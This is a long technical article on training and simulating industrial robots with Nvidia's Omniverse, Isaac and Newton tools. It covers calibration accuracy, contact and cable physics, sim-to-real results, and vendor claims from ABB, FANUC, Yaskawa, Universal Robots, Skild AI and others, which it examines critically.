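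Visual Components' software can already supply accurate motion separately. The company's *vcRrsRobotController* explains that a simulated robot can load a robot maker's controller software as a file and move as that software directs. Users can set a tolerance for the timing of rounded corners, but it can't be finer than the interval at which the simulation updates. A customer may therefore be able to combine the maker's motion with an Omniverse picture in one program, though KUKA has not presented this as the integration Nvidia described in March.

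Yaskawa has been more specific, but only about Motoman NEXT. *MOTOMAN NEXT*, a Yaskawa text in the trade press, presents Isaac Sim and cuMotion, Nvidia's path-planning software, as an alternative to the YNX Robot Simulator for experienced developers. Yaskawa says it was among the first industrial robot makers to support these tools fully. It doesn't say whether its controller software calculates the arm's motion inside Isaac Sim, as ROBOGUIDE does for FANUC. A path from cuMotion may differ from the one Yaskawa's controller would generate. Yaskawa's pages on MotoSim, which is for its conventional robots, mention no link to Nvidia.

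Yaskawa has also worked on the real robot to narrow the gap. It says its NEX-series arms have high-inertia motors so that they follow the digital model more exactly. It advertises the result as "zero gap", again without giving a measurement.

### Correct motion and correct position

A virtual controller can calculate every joint angle correctly and the real tool can still end up a centimetre from its simulated position. The controller does its calculations for an ideal arm, with links exactly as long as in the drawing. In a real arm, a link may be slightly too long, a joint's zero mark may be slightly off, and the arm sags under its own weight and the payload.

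Small angular errors matter because the arm is long. The tool's displacement is roughly the reach multiplied by the error in radians. An error of 0.2 degrees is 0.00349 radians, so at a reach of 2.5 m it moves the tool by about 8.7 mm. To keep the displacement to 0.5 mm at the same reach, the error must stay below 0.0002 radians, or about 0.011 degrees. The target in the car industry's first simulation standard was 0.001 radians, which would still allow a displacement of 2.5 mm.

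These errors do little harm when an engineer teaches positions on the real robot. The arm returns to nearly the same place each time, so the error is already part of the stored position. The errors matter when the positions come from a simulation, because the program sends the tool to places it has never been.

Kinematic calibration measures these errors and corrects for them. Hexagon's *Lifelong absolute accuracy for industrial robots* describes how ABB does it. The robot moves to 100 positions, a laser tracker measures where the tool actually goes, and software compares the measured positions with the intended ones. The usual mathematical method is least squares. If the model predicts a tool position f(q, p) from the joint angles q and the unknown errors p, the software finds the p that minimises

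Σ |mᵢ − f(qᵢ, p)|²

where mᵢ is the measured position at point i. A hundred points supply 300 coordinates, which is plenty for the few dozen unknowns in a six-joint arm. ABB stores the correction parameters in the robot's controller. When a program then asks for a position, the controller shifts its command slightly so that the imperfect arm reaches the intended point. The simulation can keep its ideal arm.

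ABB sells this as Absolute Accuracy, and said in its March announcement that it reduces positioning errors from 8–15 mm to around 0.5 mm. ABB's data sheet *Absolute Accuracy* (April 2010) gives the same two figures, so the reduction does not come from Nvidia's software, although a reader of the announcement could easily think it does. The data sheet lists Absolute Accuracy as an option, so buyers of an ABB arm should check that their order includes it.

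The 0.5 mm is an average. For the IRB 6640, a large ABB robot, the data sheet gives an average error of 0.50 mm and a maximum of 1.2 mm, with 97 per cent of positions within 1 mm. The small IRB 140 does better, at 0.35 mm on average and 0.75 mm at most. (For the IRB 4600 the sheet prints an average of 0.80 mm and a maximum of 0.40 mm, which is impossible; someone probably swapped the two.)

Whether an error of 0.5 mm is acceptable depends on the job. ABB says the lines of glue applied to phones and tablets are 0.8 to 1.8 mm wide. An error of 8 mm would put the glue in the wrong place, and 0.5 mm is still more than half the width of the narrowest line. Calibration alone would not be enough in the clip cell either, because the gripper has only 0.05 mm to spare. The engineer would also need a camera, a gripper with some give, or a final correction by hand.

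### What calibration leaves out

ABB's correction covers the arm's bending under its payload, provided the controller has the payload's correct weight and centre of gravity. It can't account for every other force. For example, a stiff cable may pull on the wrist, or the arm may bend as it presses the clip into the housing.

Motors and gears warm the arm during a shift. An aluminium structure 2.5 m long grows by about 0.6 mm when it warms by 10 °C, which is more than the entire 0.5 mm. A robot calibrated cold but run hot may therefore need a warm-up cycle or regular checks against a fixed point.

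**Wear and repair.** Gears loosen with use, and a collision can bend a link slightly. ABB's *CalibWare* manual says that a robot with Absolute Accuracy needs a new calibration after service work to regain full performance, although the standard procedure is usually enough if nobody has taken the arm's structure apart. The calibration also depends on how the robot is mounted, because an arm hanging from a ceiling bends differently from one standing on the floor.

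Calibration corrects the arm relative to its own base but does not locate the tray. If an installer bolts the tray down 3 mm from its place in the drawing, a perfectly calibrated robot will miss by 3 mm. Similarly, if the robot's base is turned by 0.1 degrees, the tool will be 3.5 mm off at a distance of 2 m. Engineers correct for this by measuring several points on the installed tray and entering its true position in the program and the simulation.

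These positions also change later because, as Bernhardt and Willnow warned, technicians often rush changes to a real line to meet a deadline. The 2001 standard already let engineers load a changed program from the factory floor back into the virtual controller. That updates the robot's instructions, but if a fixture has moved, someone still has to measure its new position and correct the 3D model.

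## Simulating contact, loose parts and cables

A calibrated arm can position a clip correctly above its housing and still fail to press it in. Until the clip touches the housing, the controller determines its motion, so the robot maker's own software can reproduce it. After contact, the motion also depends on the forces between the two parts, which may rise from zero to tens of newtons within a few hundredths of a millimetre.

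### How a simulator handles contact

Physics engines, the programs that calculate how simulated objects move, generally start from two rules. One is that solid bodies don't overlap. If g is the gap between two surfaces and N is the force pushing them apart, then

g ≥ 0, N ≥ 0 and g × N = 0

The last condition means that no force acts across an open gap. The other rule limits the friction F, which acts along the surface:

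F ≤ μN

Here μ is the coefficient of friction. If two parts press together with 10 N and μ is 0.2, friction can resist a sideways push of up to 2 N, and a harder push makes them slide. μ is rarely known well, because a trace of oil or a new batch of plating changes it. The rules also treat both parts as rigid, although a plastic housing bends.

The engine applies these rules in separate time steps. Nvidia's sample settings for a simple picking task use steps of 1/120 of a second, each split in two. A peg moving at 50 mm/s travels about 0.2 mm in each half-step, which is more than the clearance in many assembly tasks. The peg can therefore be clear of the wall at one calculation and inside it at the next, and the engine then has to push it back out.

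Simulators often treat the contact as a stiff spring. With a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, a push of 20 N leaves the two parts overlapping by 0.4 mm. A stiffer spring reduces the overlap, but in the simplest methods a spring 100 times stiffer needs time steps ten times shorter, or the simulated parts fly apart. Shorter steps require more computation, which is a problem when training runs many copies of the task. *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026), which trains robots to insert pegs without a camera, uses 12,288 simulated worlds at once.

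PhysX, the default engine in Isaac Sim, has more refined methods, but objects can still overlap. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for Isaac Sim 5.1 describe a change in the order of calculation to stop grippers from sinking into parts. According to Nvidia's *Known Physics Limitations*, a simulation restarted from a saved moment of contact may turn out differently, because PhysX can't save all its internal contact data. An engineer studying a jam should therefore restart the simulation from the beginning.

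Small errors matter most when the fit is tight. Suppose a robot pushes a 16 mm peg into a 16.1 mm hole while holding it tilted by 0.025 radians (1.4 degrees). At a depth of about 4 mm, which is the clearance divided by the tilt, the peg's tip touches one wall and its side touches the opposite rim. In a two-dimensional model, friction can lock the peg there if the depth is less than the coefficient of friction, μ, times the peg's diameter. If μ is 0.2, that limit is 3.2 mm. The peg is already deeper than that, so it can slide further in and straighten if the gripper gives a little. If μ is 0.3, the limit is 4.8 mm and the peg can jam, and pushing harder then only wedges it more firmly.

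An error in the clearance has the same effect. If the real hole is 16.06 mm wide, the peg touches both sides at a depth of about 2.4 mm and can jam even with μ at 0.2. A simulation can therefore show a smooth insertion where the real robot gets stuck if its friction coefficient is off by 0.1 or its hole width is off by 0.04 mm.

### Bin picking in ROBOGUIDE

Picking parts from a pile usually allows looser tolerances, and FANUC has built contact physics into its own program for this purpose. This is the second mode of the integration it announced in May 2026, with PhysX running behind ROBOGUIDE. As FANUC describes it, a bin-picking test goes like this:

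1. PhysX simulates the parts as a random pile in the bin.
2. ROBOGUIDE's 3D vision system identifies the positions of parts in the pile.
3. The simulated robot tries to pick one up.
4. If the robot can't extract that part, the system selects another.

The fourth step matters because a bracket in plain view may be too close to the bin wall for the gripper to grasp, or may lie under two others. Without simulated piles, an engineer would have to guess how often that happens.

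FANUC says users can complete feasibility studies this way without extensive trial and error on real parts. That is reasonable for questions of geometry. An engineer can fill the virtual bin 200 times overnight and record how many parts the robot leaves behind, whether the gripper hits the walls, and how much time the robot loses when it can't pick its first choice of part. Comparisons should be more reliable than absolute numbers. If a slimmer gripper leaves two parts per bin and a wider one leaves nine, a moderate error in friction may change both counts but probably won't reverse their order.

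Other questions still have to be tested on real parts. FANUC does not say how closely its simulated vision reproduces the gaps and noise that a 3D sensor produces on shiny or oily metal, or what collision shapes PhysX uses for the parts. Simplified collision shapes often leave out hollows, such as the notch in a bracket, so simulated brackets slide apart when real ones may hook together and come out in pairs. Grip strength is also uncertain because it depends on the oil on the parts or, for a suction cup, on how well the cup seals.

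A simple check is to tip a few dozen real parts into a bin several times and measure the pile's height and the share of parts lying flat. If the simulated piles differ on either measure, the friction or collision shapes are probably wrong.

Buyers should also ask where the part positions in a simulated test came from. In Nvidia's account of a bin-picking cell that used Intrinsic's Flowstate software, the simulated test took each object's position directly from the simulator instead of from an object detector. That is a sensible way to test grasping and path planning, but the resulting success rate doesn't account for vision errors.

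### What Newton and Isaac Lab 3.0 add

Simulating tight insertions and cables requires better contact physics than simulating a pile of brackets. Nvidia's main tool for this is Newton, an open-source physics engine for graphics processors that it started with Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Version 1.0 came out at GTC in March 2026. Nvidia's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* describes two changes directly relevant to the peg and the notched bracket.

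Newton can calculate collisions from the original CAD shape, including its hollows. It stores a grid of distances to the nearest surface (a signed distance field), with negative values inside the part, so it can quickly check whether a point on one part has entered another. The sample code sets a maximum of 128 cells. On a 50 mm connector, each cell would be about 0.4 mm wide. Newton interpolates between cells, which locates a flat face much more precisely than that, but the grid could still miss a small bevel at the mouth of a hole. An engineer should check that the grid captures these bevels, because they guide parts in.

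The engine can also simulate hydroelastic contact, which spreads pressure over a patch instead of concentrating it at a few points. A clip held at one point on each side could swivel freely between the gripper's fingers, because a single point provides no friction against twisting. A patch resists the twist, as a real fingertip does. Skild AI, which is also working with Foxconn on electronics assembly, uses both methods to train robots to assemble racks of graphics processors.

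Isaac Lab 3.0 lets developers switch the physics engine to Newton without rewriting the robot, task or reward. Nvidia suggests running the same task in both Newton and PhysX to test robustness. A policy that works in only one may depend on a quirk of that engine. Even if it works in both, it may still fail on a real robot, because an engineer who has the wrong friction value will probably use it in both simulations.

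Nvidia offered Isaac Lab 3.0 in early access in March. On 9 November, during the Conference on Robot Learning in Texas, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presented it as the latest release. It reports up to 2.5 times the training throughput of Isaac Lab 2.3 with PhysX in a test of robots handling objects using cameras. That figure measures speed, not accuracy, and the comparison changes both the Isaac Lab version and the physics engine. One early user, MicroAGI, trains a robot arm in Isaac Lab 3.0 and Newton to swap Ethernet cables.

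Newton is less settled than one might expect from its version numbers. In June, Nvidia's *Physics Backends* rated PhysX "stable" and Newton "beta" within Isaac Lab. Nvidia's *Supported Features* warned at the time that stacks of stiff contacts can behave differently in the two engines, so developers should expect to retune their settings. Isaac Sim 6.2, the current version in late November, includes Newton 1.6.1 but keeps PhysX as the default, according to Nvidia's *Release notes*.

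Nvidia's *Newton Physics Backend* still calls the Isaac Sim integration experimental. Of the robots it names as tested, only the UR5e from Universal Robots is an arm from one of the five makers. Several of the listed limitations would affect a factory cell:

- Newton drops contacts above a set number, 200 by default. In a pile of 100 brackets that each touch four others, 200 pairs are already in contact, and each pair can touch at several points. Users can raise the limit, and a message warns them when the scene exceeds it.
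- Newton does not convert units. In a scene drawn in millimetres, the 20 mm clip becomes 20 m long, with only a warning.
- Closed linkages don't work, which rules out many palletising robots unless the user breaks the loop at one joint.

None of this affects bin picking in ROBOGUIDE, which uses PhysX. FANUC has also said that Isaac Lab and the Omniverse libraries allow "high-precision" simulation of cables and insertion. It did not mention Newton in that announcement and gave no measurements for either task.

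### Cables, and Samsung's refrigerator hose

A cable is harder to simulate than a peg because its shape changes whenever something touches it. Newton divides the cable into short segments and calculates how they stretch and bend. A separate solver, suited to rigid parts, calculates the robot's motion. In each time step, the robot moves, then the cable reacts, and the force from the cable acts on the robot in the next step. That delay is harmless for a soft cable and short steps, but with a stiff cable it could make the simulated arm shake. Newton 1.5 added experimental models that treat stretching, shearing, bending and twisting separately, according to Humanoid.guide's *Newton v1.5.0 adds vectorized joint control for robot simulation*.

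Cable support again depends on the program. In the Nvidia forum thread *Newton Engine Cable (Cosserat Rod) Example (cable_twist) Support*, a user who asked about simulating cables in Isaac Sim 6.0.1 was told that they worked in standalone Newton but not yet inside Isaac Sim, and that PhysX's deformable bodies might serve in the meantime. But PhysX doesn't report contacts for those bodies, which is awkward if the robot has to react when a plug touches its socket. By November Isaac Lab could model cables through Newton, so it looks like the better place to start.

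The best-known industrial project is Samsung's, which simulates pushing the connector of a refrigerator's water hose into its housing. Lightwheel, which builds simulation models, is helping to develop Newton and is tuning the simulated parts to match measurements of real ones. Samsung plans to use the simulation to generate training data for models that turn camera images and instructions into movements.

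In March Nvidia said this work was "delivering higher precision and faster assembly lines". But in its technical article, Nvidia says only that Samsung "will use" Newton, and it shows the hose task only in simulation. Nvidia published no success rate or cycle time from a Samsung line with either statement, so the project is best regarded as development work.

Nvidia's sample code shows why Lightwheel's measurements are needed. It defines a cable 6 mm thick with a bending stiffness of 3 N·m². With one end clamped and 30 cm sticking out, such a cable would sag only about 3 mm under a 100 g weight hung from its tip, as a metal rod would. A rubber hose would sag far more. The values are presumably placeholders, but a developer who kept them to simulate a hose would train the robot on an object that is much too stiff. The same test can measure a real hose's stiffness. If a force F at the tip bends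 a free length L down by a small distance d, the stiffness is FL³/(3d).

### Results on real robots

Several research groups have trained robots on contact tasks in simulation and then tested them on real parts. The strongest results are in *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026). The team trained insertion policies in Isaac Lab for five hole shapes, with clearances from 2 mm down to 0.02 mm. The robot starts with the part in its gripper and a measured position for the hole, then corrects its movement using force sensors in its fingertips.

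The reward is a large part of the method. A policy rewarded only for moving the peg downwards learns to press before the peg is over the hole. Ma and colleagues therefore multiply the reward for downward progress by exp(−κd), where d is the sideways error and κ is a constant, so pushing earns little reward until the peg is lined up. For shapes other than a circle, the peg must also be turned to within a set angle.

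On ManipulationNet's peg-in-hole benchmark, the system achieved the first perfect score, 20 out of 20. The protocol allows human involvement, but the insertion movements were autonomous. In a separate test, a single policy trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 95.0 per cent of attempts across eight real tasks that were not part of its training. That is impressive transfer, but a factory would need a higher success rate, because a cell that makes one insertion every ten seconds would still fail 18 times an hour. The perfect benchmark score also leaves room for doubt about reliability. If each point stands for one attempt, a robot that fails one time in ten would still score 20 out of 20 about 12 per cent of the time.

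Success falls when the robot has to do more of the job itself. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), the robot had to pick up the part, turn it the right way and carry it to the target before inserting it, with cameras tracking its position. The researchers ran 60 real trials without further training on the real robot.

| Task in *Play2Perfect* | Complete successes |
|---|---|
| Insertion, 10 mm clearance | 10 of 10 |
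| Insertion, 2 mm clearance | 9 of 10 |
| Insertion, 0.5 mm clearance | 6 of 10 |
| Two-step beam assembly | 12 of 20 |
| Inserting and screwing in a leg | 5 of 10 |

With ten trials per clearance, the rates are uncertain; 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. The causes of the 18 failures are more informative. The robot dropped the part eight times, five of them during insertion, and ran out of time six times. In the other four cases, the cameras lost track of the part. Better contact physics might help with the drops but not with the tracking. Ma and colleagues avoided both problems by starting with a part in the gripper and a measured hole. A production engineer would normally set up the job the same way, using a feeder and a fixture.

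*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) tested nut, rod and gear assembly on a standard board, with 48, 49 and 50 attempts respectively on a real robot. Policies transferred better to the real robot when they grasped the part cleanly and inserted it directly than when they exploited the simulator's contact behaviour. On the nut task, the robot repeatedly dropped the nut onto the bolt instead of seating it, and flipped it over each time. The researchers suspect the cause was the reward, which accepted only one side of the nut as the top although both sides are the same. The nut task was also slow. Its 48 attempts took about 83 minutes, or more than a minute and a half each, compared with about 18 seconds for each gear attempt. The researchers also found that the board has to be fastened down, because it can shift during contact and cause failures.

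*SILO* (2026) trained policies in thousands of parallel simulations to route a cable in several stages, and it keeps a simulation running while the real robot works. The researchers report higher success rates than earlier learning methods and about half the cycle time. They believe this is the first time policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation have routed a cable in several stages on a real robot. If so, the technique was only months old when Nvidia presented cable handling as a feature of Isaac Lab.

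## Training vision and skills before the robot is installed

Most of the insertion robots in those trials began with a part in the gripper or with cameras that tracked it. The robot in the clip cell first has to find a loose clip in a tray, so it needs a trained model. A manufacturer can train a vision model on rendered images, record people doing the task and train a model to copy them, or adapt a robot foundation model that another company has trained.

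The choice depends mainly on which part of the job is hard. If the difficulty is locating the clip, a vision model is enough. It outputs a position and an angle, and an ordinary robot program, which an engineer can read and test, controls the motion. Recorded demonstrations make more sense for folding cloth, because nobody can write down a fixed list of positions for it. A foundation model should reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the manufacturer then depends on the model's supplier.

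### Training a vision model on rendered images

The engineer starts with the virtual cell, including its lamps and camera. The physics engine drops a few dozen clips into the tray, and the renderer produces the image the camera would record. The process then repeats with a new arrangement.

Labeling simulated images takes almost no work, because the simulator already has the position of every clip and can save it with the image. In photographs, someone has to mark each clip by hand, which would take 167 hours for 10,000 photographs at one minute each. Automatic labels still need a rule for hidden clips. If a clip lies under three others with one corner showing, the simulator still records its exact position, and a model trained on that label is trained to predict a position that the image may not show clearly enough to determine. One solution is to drop the label when less than, say, half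 of the clip is visible.

Domain randomisation then varies the conditions from image to image: the brightness and angle of the lamps, the roughness of the steel, the exposure time, the camera noise. ABB says Omniverse can do this automatically and produce thousands of training scenarios. No single simulated tray matches the real one exactly, but a model that copes with a wide range of simulated trays has a better chance of coping with the real one too. In mathematical terms, training looks for the model settings θ that minimise

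E[L(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here ξ is one set of conditions, L is the model's error on an image rendered under them, E is the average, and p is the range of conditions that the engineer chose. The formula doesn't include the real factory's conditions, so if they lie well outside p, low error in training doesn't show that the model will be accurate there.

When this method fails, therefore, the range is typically too narrow. For example, an engineer might vary the lamps between 30 and 60 degrees above the tray, but on winter afternoons the sun comes through a window at 15 degrees. Rendered test images won't reveal the problem if they come from the same range. An extremely wide range is also a poor choice because the model spends part of its training on trays that could never exist. It is better to photograph the real station at different times over several days and set the range somewhat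 wider than the photographs show.

Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory control systems, reported similar lessons from training a box-detection model in its Emulate3D simulator. The model needed at least 10,000 labelled images to reach acceptable accuracy. With fewer, its predictions were unstable, and it often missed boxes or reported ones that weren't there. Varying the lighting, the backgrounds, and the boxes' position and orientation significantly improved results on new images. The 10,000 figure comes from that one project, and shiny clips in a pile could need more.

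After training, the engineer tests the model on real photographs, which requires some hand labelling. A few hundred pictures may be enough if they include difficult cases, such as an oily batch of clips or a lamp near the end of its life. The engineer should measure the error in position and angle as well as the share of clips found.

The engineer then uses the failures to correct the simulation. If the model mostly misses clips near the rim, the virtual tray may be less glossy than the real one. The engineer adjusts the gloss, renders new images and retrains the model. After several rounds, the simulation will be tuned to those particular photographs, so the final test needs a separate set that nobody has used for corrections.

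Nvidia goes further in describing HyperReality, saying that synthetic images allow manufacturers to train vision models "entirely in simulation". That may work, but a few hundred real pictures cost little compared with a robot cell, and adding them to the training set might improve the model. A manufacturer can find out by training one version on real images, one on synthetic images and one on both, then testing all three on the same unseen photographs. The test set has to be reasonably large, because on 100 photographs the difference between 92 and 95 correct results can easily be chance.

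### The white paper from ABB and Nvidia

In July 2026 ABB and Nvidia published *Industrial Physical AI in High-Precision Manufacturing*, a white paper that sets out this cycle as an engineering procedure. ABB calls the cycle a "Real2Sim2Real feedback loop" in *RobotStudio®'s new capabilities*. Engineers build a digital model of the real product and station, train and check the vision model in simulation, and then install it. Data from the working cell goes back into the digital model, which is used for the next round of training.

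In the paper, ABB mainly recommends that engineers assess the risks of a vision system during design, before the customer has paid for the lamps, mounts and fixtures. It also recommends keeping the scenes, data and test results as traceable, reusable records. These would help when a part changes two years later and the engineer who built the first model has left.

ABB's announcement describes no case with measured results, such as a vision model's error on real parts before and after a round of corrections. Neither does the summary from Deloitte, a consultancy that contributed to the paper along with AsiaInfo and SKAI Intelligence. Deloitte's *Industrial Physical AI in High-precision Manufacturing* lists the firm's contribution as advice on governance, return on investment and scaling up. ABB supplies the full paper in exchange for contact details, and a manufacturer who requests it may want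 to check it for before-and-after figures.

ABB has presented a separate product for training vision models, AI Robot Trainer. American Machinist's *Training, Deploying, Optimizing AI-Powered Robotics* (2026) covered it in October, and ABB (2026) showed it with its EyeMotion camera system at an industry fair in China. A customer who can't wait for HyperReality could ask whether AI Robot Trainer accepts rendered images from another program, such as Isaac Sim.

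### Recording demonstrations on Universal Robots' arms

A vision model can locate a phone and its box, but packing the phone also involves holding the box steady, lifting a flap and pressing with the right force. Imitation learning trains a model on recordings of people doing all of this. Each recording pairs what the sensors registered at a given moment, o, with the movement that the person made next, a. In its simplest form, training then minimises the average of

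|π(o) − a|²

where π(o) is the movement that the model predicts from o.

The UR AI Trainer, which Universal Robots launched at GTC in March, makes such recordings with two pairs of arms. A person moves two small UR3e "leader" arms by hand, and two larger UR7e "follower" arms copy the motion on the real parts. The leaders push back when the followers touch something, so the operator can feel the contact. Software from Scale AI records synchronized motion, force and image data, which can be used to train a vision-language-action (VLA) model. This type of model turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

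Force matters because a gentle press and a hard one can look the same on camera. Universal Robots' *Introducing the new UR AI Trainer* argues that models often fail in production because developers trained them on lightweight research arms or with cameras alone. The company gives no figures for this and has an interest in selling its own arms for the purpose. Still, recording training data on the model of arm that will do the job removes one difference between training and production, though the lighting and fixtures can still differ.

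Next to the AI Trainer at GTC, two UR7e arms packed smartphones without an operator, using a foundation model from the start-up Generalist AI. Universal Robots does not say that Generalist trained the model on AI Trainer recordings, so the demonstration is not proof of what the AI Trainer can produce. The announcement also gives no success rate for the packing. The simulated version let people collect demonstrations with handheld devices from Haply, without real arms or phones.

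According to a company announcement on Business Wire, by June Universal Robots had examples of how to use AI Trainer recordings to train Nvidia's GR00T or test a robot's behaviour in Isaac Sim. Universal Robots and Scale AI also promised to publish a large set of industrial recordings in 2026. In July, the set was still due "later this year".

It is unclear how many recordings a new task needs, even for one product. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* reports about one hour of robot data for each task it shows. Machine Design's *The AI Trainer, the Generalist and the Cable Inserter* (2026) attributes a later demonstration, in which two UR12e arms assembled a product with a Generalist model, to "hundreds of hours" of operator-guided input. The larger figure may include earlier general training. A buyer should ask for both numbers, because someone has to pay for any hours the supplier hasn't already recorded.

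In a test at BMW, the carmaker and the Swiss start-up mimic robotics trained a robot to take soft foam covers used in car production from a bin and stand them in a narrow row with the yellow side down. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) reports that the robot completed the final stage in 31 of 40 trials after two hours of guided demonstrations. The model had already learned from industrial video, including nearly 77 hours that people recorded with wearable cameras as they handled parts. With 40 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 89 per cent. The result is promising for two hours of teaching, but a production line would need someone nearby to fix the failures.

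### When operators do the task differently

The formula for imitation learning can fail when two people demonstrate the same task in different ways. For example, one operator might always pass 40 mm to the left of a post between the tray and the housing, and the other 40 mm to the right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is halfway between the two paths, so the robot drives into the post.

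Many newer models avoid the averaging by generating one plausible movement instead, but they can still start to the left and switch to the right at the next prediction. The practical remedy is to agree on one way of doing the task, write it down, and discard recordings that depart from it. Skild AI, which develops robot models, says noisy data can be "actively harmful" and that it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends collecting data.

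Recordings can also be too perfect. If operators always pick up the clip cleanly, the model has no example of what to do when the clip slips, and a small error can put the robot in a situation that none of the recordings show. Operators should therefore record some recoveries on purpose, for instance by starting with the clip badly held.

### FANUC's T-shirt folding

FANUC demonstrated imitation learning at its new-product show in May 2026, with two CRX collaborative robots that folded T-shirts. An operator first folded shirts with the robots, and FANUC used those examples with Nvidia's GR00T N foundation model. The robots then folded shirts on their own, using cameras to follow the cloth. A shirt never lies the same way twice, so replaying a stored path would fail, and shifting the whole path to match a camera reading wouldn't help much.

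FANUC doesn't give the demonstration's success rate, folding time or number of training examples. The demonstration shows that FANUC's arms can work with GR00T N, but not how reliably.

FANUC also says that motions learned by imitation have tended to look "segmented and jerky". It doesn't explain why, but a likely cause is the way models like GR00T N generate motion. They usually predict a short run of movements, and the robot carries out some of it before the model predicts again from a new camera image. The new run may not begin exactly where the old one left off. If the first ends at 200 mm/s and the next begins at 150 mm/s, and the arm makes the change within a hundredth of a second, it brakes at 5 m/s², as hard as in many planned moves. When this happens several times a second, the arm shakes. The model also learns to copy the operator's pauses, which adds to the problem.

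FANUC says it got smooth, continuous movement by combining GR00T N with its own motion control, but it doesn't describe the method. Plausibly, the model supplies a series of target positions and FANUC's controller plans a path through them within set acceleration limits. This would suit a robot maker, because robot controllers already round off the corners between programmed moves.

However, smoothing can delay the robot's motion. At 250 mm/s, a 40-millisecond delay puts the tool 10 mm behind the model's latest instruction. That hardly matters when the robot is handling a T-shirt, but it could matter when the robot has to stop pushing as soon as a plug meets its socket. A customer with a contact task should ask to see the smoothed motion on that task.

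### Skild AI's model for ABB and Universal Robots

ABB and Universal Robots have also turned to an outside supplier, Skild AI of Pittsburgh, which announced partnerships with both in March 2026 to put its foundation model, Skild Brain, into their robots. Skild AI trains the model first on internet videos of people and many simulations in Isaac Lab and Isaac Sim, then fine-tunes it on a small amount of data from real robots (Skild AI, 2026). The appeal for a robot maker is that one model could serve many kinds of arm and many tasks.

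Skild AI's *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026) described the integration as a "goal". By August, The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026) reported that ABB and Universal Robots "are embedding" the model and that Skild's software was running on hundreds of robots. The article draws heavily on an interview with Skild's president. In September, Nvidia reported that Skild had more than 60 deployment partnerships, including its work with Foxconn. None of these accounts gives a success rate for an ABB or Universal Robots arm, or the number of the hundreds of robots that come from either company.

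Skild has published results for a newer model, S1, which it introduced in August. An operator films a task once, and S1 carries it out from the video without further training. In one test, the robot started potting a plant by itself 11 minutes after a person was recorded doing it. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* compares the model with a similar one that takes written instructions instead of a video. On tasks that neither had seen in training, S1 succeeded at 66 per cent of steps and the other model at 9 per cent.

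The 66 per cent is the success rate for single steps, and people stepped in after failures so that Skild could grade the steps that followed. At that rate, a robot would complete a ten-step task without help in 1.6 per cent of attempts, assuming each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. For the robot to complete the task 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

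Training on many demonstrations still gives better results than showing S1 a single video. Skild trained the comparison model on demonstrations of the new tasks and found that it matched S1 after roughly 380 of them and reached 86 per cent after 2,000. Nvidia estimates that 380 demonstrations take a person 50 to 100 hours, so 2,000 would take about 260 to 530 hours at the same pace. That could be worth the expense for a product that a factory will make for five years, but S1 is more useful where the task changes every week.

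Skild's August account also casts doubt on the "small amount" of fine-tuning data in its March announcement. It now says robust performance on moderately complex tasks takes tens to hundreds of hours of data from the conditions where the robot will work. Skild was promoting S1 and had reason to stress how much data the older method needs, but a manufacturer planning a budget should take the larger figure seriously.

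It is unclear whether S1 is in commercial use. Skild said in August that S1 was "already at work" with commercial partners. A month later, *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) reported that real-world deployment was planned by 2027, after tests at Nvidia's factory in Houston. Both could be true if the partners are running trials.

ABB is pursuing the same idea under its own brand. At the fair in China, it showed a GoFa collaborative robot that it says learns a task from one human demonstration.

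### GR00T by the end of 2026

On 9 November, Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, the successor to the GR00T N model that FANUC used in May. Nvidia calls it a "world action model", meaning that it predicts both which actions the robot should take and how they will change the scene. Nvidia trained it on robot and human data, including 100,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands.

According to Docca, GR00T 2 averaged 71 per cent success across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95 per cent after five. Without any demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 tasks "at least once". Those 40 may include tasks it usually fails, because a robot that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial use.

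Generalist AI's models have also improved quickly. According to The Robot Report, the company says GEN-1 averages 99 per cent success on tasks where earlier models reached 64 per cent. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* later reported results with far less data, on short and simple tasks.

| Model | Data for each new task | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | About 1 hour on the robot | 99% on average |
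| GEN-1.5 | 5 minutes | 83% on average, short tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | 3 to 12 seconds, no retraining | 59% on average, short tasks |
| GR00T 2 | 1 demonstration | 71% on average |
| GR00T 2 | 5 demonstrations | 95% on average |
| S1 | 1 video, no retraining | 66% of steps |
| BMW and mimic robotics | 2 hours of demonstrations | 31 of 40, final stage |

The results in the table can't be used to rank the models, because each developer chose its own tasks and its own definition of success. They suggest that a rough first version of a skill now takes minutes or hours of teaching. Reaching the reliability that a factory needs is harder, and an average success rate can hide tasks that often fail. For example, a model that averages 95 per cent across 50 tasks could fail half the time on five of them.

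### A camera that moves after training

A technician cleaning the cell knocks the camera, which sits 800 mm above the tray, and tilts it by one degree. The camera's view of the tray shifts by 14 mm, more than twice the width of a clip.

The damage depends on the kind of model. A vision model will probably still find the clips in the image, and only the conversion from image to robot coordinates will be wrong. The technician can correct that in a few minutes by photographing a calibration target. A model trained on demonstrations often has no separate conversion to correct. It learned to link images from one camera position directly to movements, and may now reach 14 mm to the side every time. If nobody can put the camera back exactly, the operators may have to record new demonstrations.

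Training can prepare a model for this. In simulation, the engineer varies the camera's position along with the other conditions. With real recordings, operators have to move the camera between sessions, and the model needs more examples because it must infer the camera's position from fixed objects in view, such as the rim of the tray.

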